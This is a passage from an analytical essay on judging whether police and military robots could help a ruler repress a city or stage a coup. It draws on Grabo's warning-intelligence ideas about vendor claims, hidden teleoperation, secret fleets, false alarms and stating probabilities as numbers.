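The first row compares the hours SUPCON advertises with the hours logged in Hangzhou. The logged hours may be low partly because the city did not always need the robots.

Vendor claims are harder to spot when a second source repeats them. Grabo calls it false confirmation when reports seem independent but have the same origin. In Hangzhou, the company and the police both speak well of the robots, but People's Daily Online reports that an IT officer in the city's traffic police was a key member of the development team. The police may be right about the robots, but because they helped to build them, their praise doesn't independently confirm the company's claims.

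Hidden operators often steer robots at public events. At the IFA electronics fair in September 2026, people with controllers were steering almost all of the humanoids whose boxing and dancing had spread online, according to Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026). Robot makers' videos also often leave it unclear who or what is in control. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten of them. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled autonomous, one had a partial label, five did not say, and the site could not check the last. None disclosed that a person was steering.

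Cutting the radio link is a crude test, because it stops robots that depend on an AI model in a distant data centre as well as those controlled by a remote human operator. The result is still useful, since in both cases somebody outside the robot can switch it off.

The first five mistakes make machines look more capable than they are, and the sixth makes them look less capable. In the repression case, machines supported by 24,000 people take over the work of 40,000, and an organisation of that size would be very hard to hide. A few hundred armed machines near the seat of government would be much easier to hide. They could not hold the city, but they might be enough for a coup. The assessment should therefore give the size of the largest secret fleet the assessor could plausibly have missed.

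A ruler may be able to keep the machines' purpose secret without hiding them. Grabo notes that simple ruses have often worked in war, such as describing a deployment as an exercise, and a ministry could similarly describe crowd-control robots as flood equipment. A ruler could also exaggerate what the robots can do. If officers believe that a parade of robots can replace them, some may obey for that reason, and the robots will have helped the ruler without doing any of the ten tasks.

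### When to warn

An assessor can raise a false alarm, warning of a capability that does not arrive, or miss one that does. Fewer of one usually means more of the other, so the right balance depends on what each costs. If a safeguard costs K and would prevent harm worth L, it is worth adopting when

probability of the harm > K ÷ L

Suppose the city's parliament could require independent control of police robots, and that the harm prevented would be 50 times the cost. The requirement is then worth adopting if the probability of that harm is above 2 per cent. Grabo similarly argues that a judgement in early December 1941 of even a 10 per cent chance of attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet.

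The report should still include the one combination in 16 in which machines save the government, alongside the 15 in which they do not. Grabo thinks that analysts who always present the worst case lose all credibility, and that repeated false alarms make people doubt the correct one that follows. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, so several warnings that were right when analysts issued them looked false afterwards. The French and Dutch had not alerted their forces when the attack came in May.

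Earlier mistakes can have the same effect decades later. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) describes how American intelligence predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine in great detail, yet France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because they remembered the false claims about Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Ikani therefore judges a warning by whether the analysis was right, whether it reached the people who could act, and whether they took it seriously.

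A good warning can also look like a false alarm if the people who heard it prevented the harm. If parliament puts the city's robots under independent control and no ruler ever misuses them, nobody can prove the warning was necessary. Assessors can protect themselves a little by writing down beforehand what they expect to see, by what date, and what would show they were wrong.

They should also give probabilities as numbers. Grabo reports that words such as "probably" and "might" mean different things even to analysts who have long discussed the same evidence. But an agreed figure can hide disagreement. If four assessors put the chance that machines could close the city's gap within two years at 2 per cent and a fifth puts it at 30, the average is about 8 per cent, which none of them believes. The report should give both figures and the fifth assessor's reasons, since in Grabo's experience,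 when a warning failed, the minority had more often than not been right.
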